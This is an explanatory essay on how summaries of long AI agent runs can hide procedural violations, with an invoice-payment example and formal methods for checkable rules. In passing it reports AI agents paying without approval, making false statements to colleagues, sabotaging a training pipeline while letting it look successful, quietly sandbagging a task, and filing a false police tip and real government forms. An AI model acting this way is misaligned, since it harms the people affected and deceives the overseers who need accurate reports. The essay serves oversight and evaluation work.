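# Procedural violations hidden when overseers review summaries of AI agent runs

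## Long agent runs, their summaries and rules about process

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task. It runs code, searches files, sends messages or makes payments, reads the results, and chooses its next step. Companies and researchers now give agents tasks that take hours or days. The people responsible for the agents' conduct often judge the work from a summary, because reading everything the agent did would take too long. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out that the agent acted without permission, misled someone or broke a promise.

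*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses tools, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. A *run*, which many papers call a "trajectory", is everything the agent does between receiving a task and ending it. Each *tool call* in a run is one action on the world or one query of it, together with the arguments the agent supplied and the result returned.

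Many current models also write text for themselves before they act or answer, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. The *full record* is everything the logging system kept from the run, before anyone condenses it. An *overseer* is the person or model that judges whether the run was acceptable, and a *monitor* is a model in that role, usually one that flags runs for people to review. Overseers want access to the reasoning trace because, as OpenAI argued in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading it for signs of misbehavior can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

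### How long the runs are

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, measured from when the agent started work to when it stopped. Growth was concentrated in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Those figures come from interactive sessions, where a user could step in, and they are already old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model for hard technical tasks, can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's own testing.

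The records of these runs have grown too. When Transluce, a research lab, released a tool for analyzing the transcripts of agents such as GPT-4o, it said the transcripts were difficult to analyze because a single one could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. A human operator sent it 57 messages. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens.

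At the usual rough rate of three English words to four tokens, those 13 million tokens come to nearly ten million words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 16 weeks to finish, and nobody reads code that fast. At $8 per million input tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2, one pass by a model would cost a little over $100, not counting any text the tools returned. A full reading by machine is therefore affordable for a single run that matters, though monitors miss more as records get longer. The main obstacle to a full human reading is the time it takes. Dubois and colleagues want researchers to read some transcripts in full, but call reading all of them impractical for a large dataset.

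On simple tasks, a person can often approve each step as it happens instead of reviewing the run afterwards. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that customers gave its models, but in 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. New users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They were still supervising, but had moved from approving steps to watching for problems, which works only if problems are visible in what they watch.

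People at a large company can read an even smaller share of agent runs. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in ten thousand, set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, which is somewhat reassuring, but a violation that the monitor didn't flag and no employee noticed had little chance of reaching a reviewer.

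### Who writes the summary

A *summary*, in the broad sense, is any shorter account of a run that an overseer reads in place of the full record. Summaries vary widely, so it helps to ask who wrote each one and what its author had seen.

The most familiar summary is the agent's own final report, the closing message in which it tells the user what it did. The agent is reporting on its own conduct, and it may also be a less reliable source than one would expect. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, sub-agents did most of the work, and the lead agent's context went through eight compactions, in which software replaces earlier text with a shorter version to make room. A lead agent in that position has to write its report partly from condensed notes and partly from what its sub-agents told it, so even an honest report can have gaps that the lead agent does not know about.

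A monitor's summary comes from a separate model that has read all or part of the record. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic used such summaries to look for misuse of the feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The summarizer condensed an interaction of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens into a few hundred, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and metadata such as the languages in use. Those categories are useful for finding misuse by users, such as running a click farm, but they don't include whether the agent had permission for a given step or the order in which it took the steps. A summarizer might mention either one, but only by chance.

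Sumers and colleagues gave a model hundreds of these short summaries at a time, typically all from one user, and had it write a report on the overall pattern. This technique, called hierarchical summarization, brings out harms that no single interaction reveals. But the second model works from the first model's text, so if a summary doesn't mention that the agent lacked permission, the second model can't report it. Anthropic's system reduces this problem by having the model cite representative interactions, which reviewers then open for themselves.

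The shortest account of a run is a bare score. It may come from a program that compares the end of the run with a correct answer, or from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories and reduces an interaction to one number. According to Pilditch and colleagues, a final score obscures discarded strategies, changes of course and attempts to game the evaluation, among other things.

People can follow scores and summaries for days and miss something an agent has plainly written down. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August risk report, describes such a case. Several Claude agents sharing a notebook had to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. Researchers followed the work mainly through automated scores, the datasets and summaries. One agent grew uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new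 techniques and only polish old ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents read it and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the decision.

Some providers show customers a model-written summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning trace itself. A company that uses an agent from such a provider may believe that its reviewers are reading the agent's raw reasoning, when they are reading a summary written by a model that the company did not choose and whose instructions it cannot see.

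### Results, process and an invoice

Some rules concern results, such as whether a supplier received the right sum or software passes its tests. An overseer can check these by inspecting the end state of a run. A *process rule* concerns how the agent reached that state, such as the order of its steps, the permissions it held and whether it kept its promises. Two runs can end in the same state when only one of them broke a process rule, and an overseer then cannot tell from that state which one did.

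A *procedural violation* is a breach of a process rule, whether or not the result is correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct result through such a breach. They criticize current benchmarks for giving an agent that bypasses authorization or makes up a confirmation the same score as one that follows every required step. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score contained at least one procedural violation, which suggests that the problem is not rare.

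Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a manager must approve each amount before the agent pays it. An invoice arrives for $4,800. The supplier forgot to include a $500 delivery charge that the contract allows, so the correct amount is $5,300.

- **Run A.** The manager approves the invoice at $4,800. The agent then notices the missing charge, changes the amount to $5,300, and pays.
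- **Run B.** The agent notices the missing charge first and changes the amount to $5,300. The manager approves the invoice at $5,300, and the agent pays.

The supplier receives the same, correct amount in both runs. Every part of the summary "Approval was obtained, the amount was corrected and the invoice was paid" is also true of both. But only run A breaks the rule, because no manager approved $5,300 in that run.

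The summary doesn't specify the order of events. A reader who assumes they happened in the order in which the summary lists them would correctly find a violation in run A but wrongly find one in run B. A longer summary wouldn't by itself help. It could include the supplier's name, the relevant clause of the contract and the payment reference, and still fit both runs.

The company requires approval so that a person looks at the amount before the money leaves, and in run A nobody looked at the $5,300. The supplier got what it was owed, but if the agent had misread the contract, the same steps would have sent the wrong sum, and the summary would still have included the words "approval was obtained".

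Run A contains an **unauthorized step**, an action the agent took without the permission it needed at that moment. Permissions have a scope, and the approval in run A does not cover the payment. Permission must also be in place when the agent acts. If the manager accepts the $5,300 when checking the books the next day, that may settle the matter for the company, but the agent still had no permission when it paid.

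**Deception midway** means that the agent leads someone to believe something false during the run, even if it later becomes true. In run C, the agent changes the amount to $5,300 and needs a colleague in accounts to schedule the payment. It tells the colleague that the manager has approved the new amount, although the manager has not yet seen it. The colleague relies on this and schedules the payment for the afternoon. The manager approves $5,300 an hour later, and the money goes out on time. The payment satisfies the approval rule. An overseer who checks the agent's message against the company's system at the end of the day will find an approval for exactly that amount, and may wrongly conclude that the message was true when the agent sent it.

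An agent can make a false statement without meaning to deceive, for example because it misread a status field. Two of the checks that Cao and colleagues propose can expose false statements. One compares the agent's claims about its actions with the tool calls it made, and the other compares the data it passes on with the data it retrieved. Neither check shows whether the agent knew the statement was false. The reasoning trace, if an overseer has it, is often the best evidence on that question.

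In a **broken commitment**, the agent promises to do something, or not to do it, and then breaks the promise. Run D goes like run B, except that early on the agent promises the manager that it will ask before emailing the supplier. Later, without asking, it emails the supplier to confirm the delivery charge. The company has no rule about emails to suppliers. The obligation comes from the promise the agent made during the run, so an overseer who checks only the company's list of permissions will find nothing wrong with the email. In a summary, the email might even look diligent: "The agent confirmed the charge with the supplier."

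These violations can occur together, which makes them much harder to catch from a summary. In an experiment described on Anthropic's alignment blog, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training pipeline by replacing the required vectors with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also intervened without authorization, but they disclosed it. An overseer who read only the agents' own accounts could have caught those models, but would have had to know what to ask to catch Gemini.

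## Writing process rules that a run can be checked against

Before a run starts, an overseer can decide what to ask by turning the agent's instructions into rules that a person or a program can check against the record. Two honest reviewers could still disagree about whether run A broke the rule "A manager must approve each amount before the agent pays it", even though the rule seems checkable. In that run, the manager approved $4,800 and the agent paid $5,300. One reviewer might argue that the manager had approved the invoice and the agent merely corrected a detail.

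A stricter wording leaves less room for dispute. For every payment, the record must show that a manager had already approved the same invoice for the same amount, and that nobody withdrew the approval before the payment. A program can check this by looking for a matching earlier approval for each payment. Run A fails because the amounts, $4,800 and $5,300, don't match, and run B passes. The new wording settles whether an approval covers an invoice or a sum, and whether a manager can withdraw it, both of which the original left open. Someone at the company has to make those decisions, preferably before seeing a run that depends on them.

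### Extracting rules from an agent's instructions

An agent's instructions may contain a hundred such sentences. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to find the rules in the instructions and then judge runs against them.

AgentPex first converts the record of a run into a common format that contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent), a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts, and all messages among user, agent and tools in order. The later stages use only this converted record and the description of the task, so AgentPex cannot detect that the manager approved the invoice by phone if nobody logged the call.

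Next, a model reads the instructions and tool descriptions and writes rules, with a separate request for each kind. The table gives examples of the four main kinds, with matching examples for the company that pays invoices.

| Kind of rule | Airline agent in the paper | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output: what the agent may tell people, and how | Give no subjective comments | State the exact amount when asking for approval |
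| Transition: the order of steps, and which steps may happen together | Make one tool call at a time, and send the user no text alongside it | Get approval before paying |
| Forbidden sequence: a pair of tool calls that must not follow each other | Do not cancel a reservation right after sending a certificate | Do not pay right after changing the amount |
| Argument: which values a tool call may contain | Use only payment methods in the customer's profile | Pay only an amount that a manager approved |

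The kinds of rule overlap, so one can catch a violation that another misses. The forbidden sequence catches run A only if the agent pays immediately after changing the amount. An agent that looked up the supplier's address in between would not break the sequence rule, but it would still break the argument rule.

AgentPex also predicts a final state and a plan, which is the series of tool calls expected for the task. In the paper's worked example, an agent cancelled the two flights a customer wanted cancelled but didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. AgentPex flagged this as a departure from the plan. The extra lookup is sensible because a tool call can fail silently, but a written instruction is stronger grounds for calling something a violation than a model's guess at a good plan.

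In the last stage, a separate model call judges the run against each kind of rule. Each call makes a checklist from the rules, looks for evidence in the record, counts the breaches and gives a score from 0 to 100. Judging with GPT-5 mini cost about two cents a run. The paper suggests using a stronger model for extraction, which is harder, and a cheaper one for judging.

An agent's standing instructions rarely change between runs, so one set of extracted rules can be used to check many runs. The airline agent's instructions yielded 68 output rules and 36 transition rules, few enough for a person to read and correct, which seems worth an hour. When the developers sampled ten extracted rules, they found nine fully supported by the instructions and one that had lost a condition. A lost condition could turn "get approval for payments above $1,000" into "get approval for payments", and every small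 payment made without approval would then look like a violation.

The developers tested AgentPex on 424 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini produced 140 runs each, and GPT-4.1 produced 144. The benchmark scores a run by the final state of the database and the agent's final communication. AgentPex found a procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score. Human reviewers checked 13 output violations that AgentPex flagged in the telecom runs and agreed with all of them. They checked only two judgments of "compliant", so the check gives little idea of how many violations the tool misses.

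### Grading violations by severity

Most of those violations were small. AgentPex counted 723 in the Claude runs, and 449 of them were the same breach, in which the agent sent the customer text in the same message as a tool call, against its instructions. *Willful Disobedience* gives a figure of 128 out of 140 Claude runs for this. If that is the number of runs with this breach, which is the most natural reading, only 12 runs were free of it, and at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs contained it. This one rule about message format could account for nearly all of the 83%. A skeptic can fairly say that people worry about more serious violations when an agent has access to the company's bank account.

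o4-mini never sent text alongside a tool call, and it scored best of the three models on transition rules, which govern the order of steps, with 80.6 against 59.2 for Claude. But it was also the only model that skipped required authentication, a more serious violation because it can let strangers into accounts. Seven times, it changed customers' accounts without checking who they were. Someone who chose an agent by counting violations, or by the average score on transition rules, could easily pick o4-mini despite these failures.

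AgentPex does grade severity to some extent. Its judges treat a forbidden step that went through as worse than one the agent corrected, and the final score gives some kinds of rule more weight:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the score from judge $i$, $w_i$ is its weight (3, 2 or 1), and $C$ is the set of judges the developers class as critical. A run can't score higher than the lowest score from a critical judge. However, the judges for output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, while the judge for transition rules has a weight of only 2.

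This formula can give a run with a serious violation about the same score as one with only minor faults. The agent that cancelled the right two flights scored 85 because it made four remarks that were subjective or too polite. If the invoice agent paid $5,300 without approval, and the transition judge gave it zero while the other six judges noticed nothing wrong, that run would also score about 85 or a little more.

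It makes more sense to grade each rule by what it protects. If the agent had misread the contract, the company would have lost money it might not get back, so one breach of the approval rule should fail the run, however well the rest of it went. For text alongside a tool call, the harm depends on the content. "Let me look that up" is harmless and can go into a monthly count, where a sudden rise might still be informative. But "Your refund has gone through", sent together with the refund request, tells the customer about a result that the agent hasn't seen yet.

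Some cases are harder to grade. Claude did sums in its own text 11 times when its instructions required a calculator tool. In the paper's example, it correctly added $248 and $259. Whether that matters depends on whether the developer meant the instruction as an order or as advice, which long prompts often leave unclear. The paper recommends policies that distinguish the two. The grades are also best set before anyone reads the runs, because a correct result makes a shortcut look forgivable.

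### Checking what the agent says against what it did

AgentPex depends on a particular agent's instructions. In Procedure-Aware Evaluation, Cao and colleagues instead define four conditions that apply to agents in general. They first sort an agent's actions into reads (retrieving information), writes (changing something) and communications (sending messages to users). In the invoice example, opening the contract is a read, while changing the amount and paying are writes. Telling a colleague that the manager has approved is a communication if that category includes messages to people other than the user, as it should for this purpose.

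In the formulas below, $\tau$ is the whole run and $t$ is a step in it. $A_t^R$, $A_t^W$ and $A_t^C$ are what the agent reads, writes and communicates at that step, and $A_t^{agent}$ is all three together. $O^{ctx}$ is the policy the agent received, and $O^{sys}_{\leq t}$ is everything tools have returned up to step $t$. $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

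Policy compliance requires every action to obey the policy:

$$I_{pc}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ A_t^{agent} \text{ satisfies } O^{ctx}]$$

Policy faithfulness requires whatever the agent tells people about the policy to be in the policy:

$$I_{pf}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{policy claims in } A_t^C \subseteq O^{ctx}]$$

Execution consistency requires the agent's claims about its own actions to match those actions:

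$$I_{ec}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{the actions claimed in } A_t^C \text{ match those in } A_t^R \text{ and } A_t^W]$$

Data faithfulness requires the facts that the agent passes on to come from what it has retrieved so far:

$$I_{df}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{data in } A_t^C \subseteq O^{sys}_{\leq t}]$$

Run A fails the first condition. In Run C, the agent told a colleague about an approval that the manager didn't give until an hour later. This run fails the fourth condition because the subscript $\leq t$ excludes the later approval.

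To count corrupt successes, Cao and colleagues multiply the benchmark's own verdict $U$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) by the four conditions and two more. The additional ones are whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered the user's questions:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

A single zero makes the product zero. They applied this to GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, another customer service benchmark, with four attempts at each task and GPT-5 as the judge. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral at the high end. On retail tasks, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi by the ordinary score, 68% to 61%, but less often with the conditions applied, 16% to 27%.

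The authors then checked by hand all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Some of the false alarms were quibbles over wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". They didn't check the runs that the judge had passed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

The range also needs some care because the formula treats minor and serious violations alike. An unanswered customer question counts as much as an unauthorized payment, though few companies would consider them equally serious. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. Serious violations were still common. Breaches of policy compliance, which are actions the rules did not allow, were the largest group of GPT-5's errors in the airline runs, at 35%.

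The review also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Some tasks didn't account for every legitimate solution. In some cases, a check written in ordinary language accepted an alternative solution, but a comparison of databases penalized it. The simulated customer also sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act and the benchmark recorded a success by accident.

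A company that writes its own rules can make the same mistakes. If its approval rule counts only approvals recorded in the accounts system, a run in which the manager approved by email will be marked as a violation. Trying each rule on a few runs with known answers, such as runs A and B, would expose many such errors before the company relies on the rule.

These percentages are not estimates for current agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, and the three models that Cao and colleagues tested date from August to December 2025. All of them handled short conversations with simulated customers. I expect the methods to apply better to longer tasks than the percentages do.

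### When the instructions leave something out

A rule that nobody wrote down can't be extracted. AgentPex takes only rules that the instructions state directly, which stops it from inventing obligations but also leaves it blind to whatever the developer forgot. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, contains a striking example. It describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models:

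- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

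On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited five things: buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data and making destructive submissions. They did not prohibit forms in general. Claude sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

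The tip ended up in spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them on October 7. The logs already contained evidence of the tip, so better logging alone would not have revealed it sooner.

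An overseer who checked the run against the five written prohibitions might well have passed it. Claude didn't log in, open an account or buy anything, and it's debatable whether a false tip is "destructive", since many people would take the word to mean deleting or damaging something. A program could check a ban on all forms, but that would also rule out search boxes. "Send nothing that a person or an office may act on" is closer to what the developers presumably wanted, though a model or a person would have to judge each case.

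A data faithfulness check would have caught the tip without any rule about forms, because nothing Claude had retrieved supported the claim to have seen someone. The check would have to cover text an agent types into a form as well as its messages to the user. A general condition like this is useful alongside a list of prohibitions because it can catch violations the list misses, and such a list will always have gaps.

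Other cases in the report involve limits that did exist. Fortune describes a Claude model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, reporting that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice environments failed to load. A program could catch this by flagging any submission to an address outside the practice environment. For the URL shorteners, checking the address that the agent supplied would reveal only the shortener, so the overseer needs the address that the tool finally opened.

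Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", meaning that Claude can't finish the task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests looking for missing rules at the steps that might fail. For each one, the developer can write down what the agent is allowed to try next.

### Adding rules that arise during a run

Even complete instructions wouldn't cover run D, because the agent broke a promise it made during the run. It told the manager that it would ask before emailing the supplier, then emailed without asking. AgentPex extracts its policy rules from the system prompt and tool descriptions, and the policy in Cao and colleagues' formulas is fixed in advance.

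Their framework does catch some broken promises. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their confirmation, and then never made the tool call. A judge comparing words with actions can notice that the expected action is missing. Run D has no missing action, only an extra email that looks ordinary to anyone who has forgotten the promise.

People also add rules during a run. Halfway through, the manager might write, "Don't pay this supplier until Monday." If several agents share the work, the one that makes the payment may never receive that message. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested how well such information survives as it passes between agents. In one test, they gave an agent an exact identifier to pass on and measured how far it traveled through the team. On average, it got 94% of the way with the best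 of four models and 63% with the worst. Agents that had to combine messages from several others tended to drop a constraint that only one of them had passed on, and the final output could still look complete. The four models were small, so stronger models may lose less.

To check rules of this kind, an overseer can run a second extraction over the messages and build a dated list of commitments and restrictions. Each entry needs the original words, who said them to whom, what they require or forbid, when they took effect and what would end them. For run D the entry would be: no email to the supplier, from the moment of the promise until the manager agrees. A further condition in the style of Cao and colleagues, which they do not themselves propose, would then be:

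$$I_{cm}(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\forall k,\ \forall t \text{ with } s_k < t < e_k:\ A_t^{agent} \text{ satisfies } c_k]$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th restriction on the list, $s_k$ is the step at which it took effect, and $e_k$ is the step at which it ended. A promise to do something needs a slightly different test, namely whether the agent did it before the deadline.

The extraction should record when a restriction ends as well as when it begins. If it misses a later message from the manager saying "Go ahead and contact them", a permitted email will look like a broken promise. It should probably list only promises that name a definite action, because an assurance like "I'll keep you posted" commits the agent to almost nothing that anyone could check. A promise by the lead agent should also bind its sub-agents, or the lead could technically keep its promise by having another agent send the email.

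A model other than the agent should compile the list from the messages themselves, because an agent that has lost track of a promise will leave it out.

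## What a summary must keep for each rule to stay checkable

With the rules and promises on a list, the overseer still has to apply them, often without the full record. Write $r$ for a run, $s(r)$ for its summary, and $v(r)$ for the verdict that a careful reader of the full record would reach on one rule. The overseer can judge that rule from the summary only if some function $g$ satisfies

$$v(r) = g(s(r)) \quad \text{for every run } r.$$

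Such a function $g$ exists exactly when any two runs with the same summary get the same verdict. If two runs have the same summary but different verdicts, $g$ would have to return two verdicts for one summary. If no such pair exists, $g$ can map each summary to the verdict shared by all runs with that summary.

Runs A and B are such a pair. Both can be truthfully summarized as "Approval was obtained, the amount was corrected and the invoice was paid", but only run A breaks the approval rule. A smarter reader might guess more accurately which run the summary describes, perhaps from how often agents do things in each order, but still couldn't be certain.

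The condition applies to one rule at a time, so the same sentence is enough to check whether the agent paid the invoice. Even a one-word summary, "violated" or "compliant", meets the condition if its writer read the whole run and applied the rule correctly. This works for short runs, but it fails when a run is so long that several summarizers each read a part, because none of them may see both the approval and the payment. It also fails when the overseer thinks of a new rule after the summarizer has finished.

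### The approval rule as a three-state machine

One way to find out what a summary must keep is to ask what someone reading the run step by step would have to remember. For the approval rule, this is very little. At any moment, the invoice is in one of three states:

- **N:** there is no valid approval.
- **A:** there is a valid approval.
- **V:** the agent has violated the rule, and this is permanent.

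State A is unrelated to run A. Three kinds of event move the invoice between states, and nothing else the agent does changes its state.

| Event | From N | From A | From V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | A | A | V |
| Change the amount | N | N | V |
| Pay | V | N | V |

A payment uses up the approval, so it moves the invoice from A to N, and a second payment would need a new approval. A manager's withdrawal of an approval has the same effect as a change of amount.

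The invoice starts each run in state N. In run A, the approval moves it to state A, the change moves it back to N, and the payment moves it to V. In run B, the change leaves it in N, the approval moves it to state A, and the payment returns it to N without a violation.

The table is a small example of what Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, calls a security automaton. One of Schneider's examples has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps, and stops the program before a violation, can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone by anything afterwards. Basin et al. (2012) count access rules that depend on history as safety properties. The approval rule is one of these, so no event leads out of V, not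 even a later approval.

The states must fit the rule exactly. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose checking an agent's actions against a small set of running values, including a yes/no flag for whether an approval has occurred, instead of re-reading the whole run at each step. They call these values a sufficient statistic, meaning that they hold everything a policy needs from earlier steps. This is correct for their own approval policy, which requires only that an approval step appear somewhere earlier in the run, but not for the invoice rule. In run A, the flag turns to "yes" at $4,800 and stays there when the agent changes the amount, so the $5,300 payment is allowed. Resetting the flag after every change and every payment would fix this, and the flag would then distinguish state N from state A.

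### Splitting the run into segments

If one reader goes through the run in order, or each summarizer waits for the previous one, the only state to carry forward is N, A or V. But summarizers often work on separate segments at the same time, so the one reading the fifth segment has no record of whether the fourth ended with a valid approval. That summarizer can still record the state its segment would end in for each possible starting state.

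Mytkowicz, Musuvathi and Schulte (2014), in *Data-Parallel Finite-State Machines*, used this method to speed up tasks such as text search. They split the input into chunks, ran every chunk from all possible starting states at once, and then kept the result whose starting state matched the previous chunk's ending state. On eight processor cores, this was up to 21 times faster than the ordinary method. They credit the idea to Ladner and Fischer and to Hillis and Steele. The method works just as well when the chunks are segments of an agent's run and the readers are language models.

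Each segment's summary must therefore carry a function from starting state to ending state. With three states there are $3^3 = 27$ such functions. This is a case of the general limit of $|Q|^{|Q|}$ for $|Q|$ states, which appears in a proof by Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*. Since V always leads to V, only the endings from N and from A can vary, which leaves $3 \times 3 = 9$. Only six of the nine can actually arise:

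| Ending if the segment starts in N | Ending if it starts in A | Shortest example |
|---|---|---|
| N | A | No relevant event |
| A | A | Approve |
| N | N | Change |
| V | N | Pay |
| V | A | Pay, approve |
| V | V | Change, pay |

Under each of the three missing functions, an invoice that started with a valid approval would end in a worse state than one that started without it. The states, from worst to best, are V, N and A. None of the three events can move an invoice in a worse state ahead of one in a better state, so no sequence of them can either.

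Six possibilities fit into three bits, and all nine would fit into four. Fewer than six values would not be enough, because any two rows of the table end in different states from at least one starting state. If those end states are N and A, a payment in the next segment leads to different verdicts. A page of prose about the segment can fail because it doesn't make clear whether the change came before or after the approval.

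To judge two segments together, the overseer feeds the ending of one into the other:

$$f_{12}(q) = f_2(f_1(q))$$

Suppose the cut falls just before the payment. Then the first segment is "approve, change" in run A and "change, approve" in run B, and the second segment is "pay" in both.

| Starting state | Run A, after segment 1 | Run A, after segment 2 | Run B, after segment 1 | Run B, after segment 2 |
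|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | **V** | A | **N** |
| A | N | V | A | N |
| V | V | V | V | V |

Both runs start in N, so the top row gives their verdicts, showing a violation in run A and none in run B. The same prose summary, "The manager approved the invoice and the agent corrected the amount", could have described the first segment of both runs.

How the segments are grouped makes no difference, because combining their functions is associative. Someone can combine a hundred segments into ten groups and the ten groups into one function, and the result still fits into three bits and gives the right verdict. A summary of summaries rarely keeps everything that matters for a rule, but this one does. Moving the cut doesn't change the verdict either. If it falls right after the approval in run A, the second segment becomes "change, pay", and its function gives a violation from every starting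 state.

A segment's summarizer often needs to know little about what came before. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that different starting states tend to lead to the same few states after a short input. In the invoice machine, N and A lead to the same state as soon as the manager approves or the agent changes the amount. A payment therefore depends on an approval from an earlier segment only if neither event has happened yet in its own segment.

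This assumes that the summarizer identifies the events correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. Similarly, an agent might pay through a payment tool, through a bank's website, or by asking a sub-agent to do it. If the summarizer classifies "Looks fine, I'll check tomorrow" as an approval, the three bits it produces will be wrong.

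### What disappears when time steps merge

The one-sentence summary of runs A and B leaves out the order of events and keeps only three yes/no variables: approved, changed and paid. Each is "yes" if the event happened at any point in the run. Causal abstraction researchers study when a few coarse variables like these can replace many detailed ones and still correctly predict the effect of an intervention.

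*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) explains the usual test of whether an abstraction is consistent. One can intervene in the detailed model and then translate the outcome into coarse terms, or translate first and make the equivalent intervention in the coarse model. The abstraction is consistent if both routes give the same result. In run A, moving the change to before the approval removes the violation in the detailed model. In the coarse model, all three variables remain "yes", so the verdict cannot differ.

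*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) explains that such failures arise because different changes to the details can produce the same change in the coarse variable. In its example, $X_1$ influences $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ influences $X_2$. Raising the average $\bar{X}$ affects the average $\bar{Y}$ if done through $X_1$ but not through $X_2$, so someone who knows only the averages cannot predict the effect. Even the direction of cause and effect between the averages depends on which actions are available. The variable "approved" has the same defect. Nobody can say what would have happened if the manager had approved the invoice during this segment without specifying when the approval occurs.

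A summary preserves the history if the summarizer merges only details that "work the same way" under the interventions one cares about (Beckers and Halpern, 2018, *Abstracting Causal Models*). For the approval rule, the summarizer can put two stretches of events in the same class only if they lead to the same ending from every starting state. The six functions are exactly these classes. "Approve, pay" and "change" belong to the same class because both leave the invoice in N, whether it starts in N or A. Exchanging one for the other never affects a later verdict on the approval rule, although it matters to the supplier.

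So an abstraction can be sound for one question and useless for another. In an example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a model that merges two doses of a drug into a single treatment variable gets the observed correlations right but the effects of interventions wrong. In the invoice case, a summary that merges time steps still shows whether the agent paid, but not whether it had permission.

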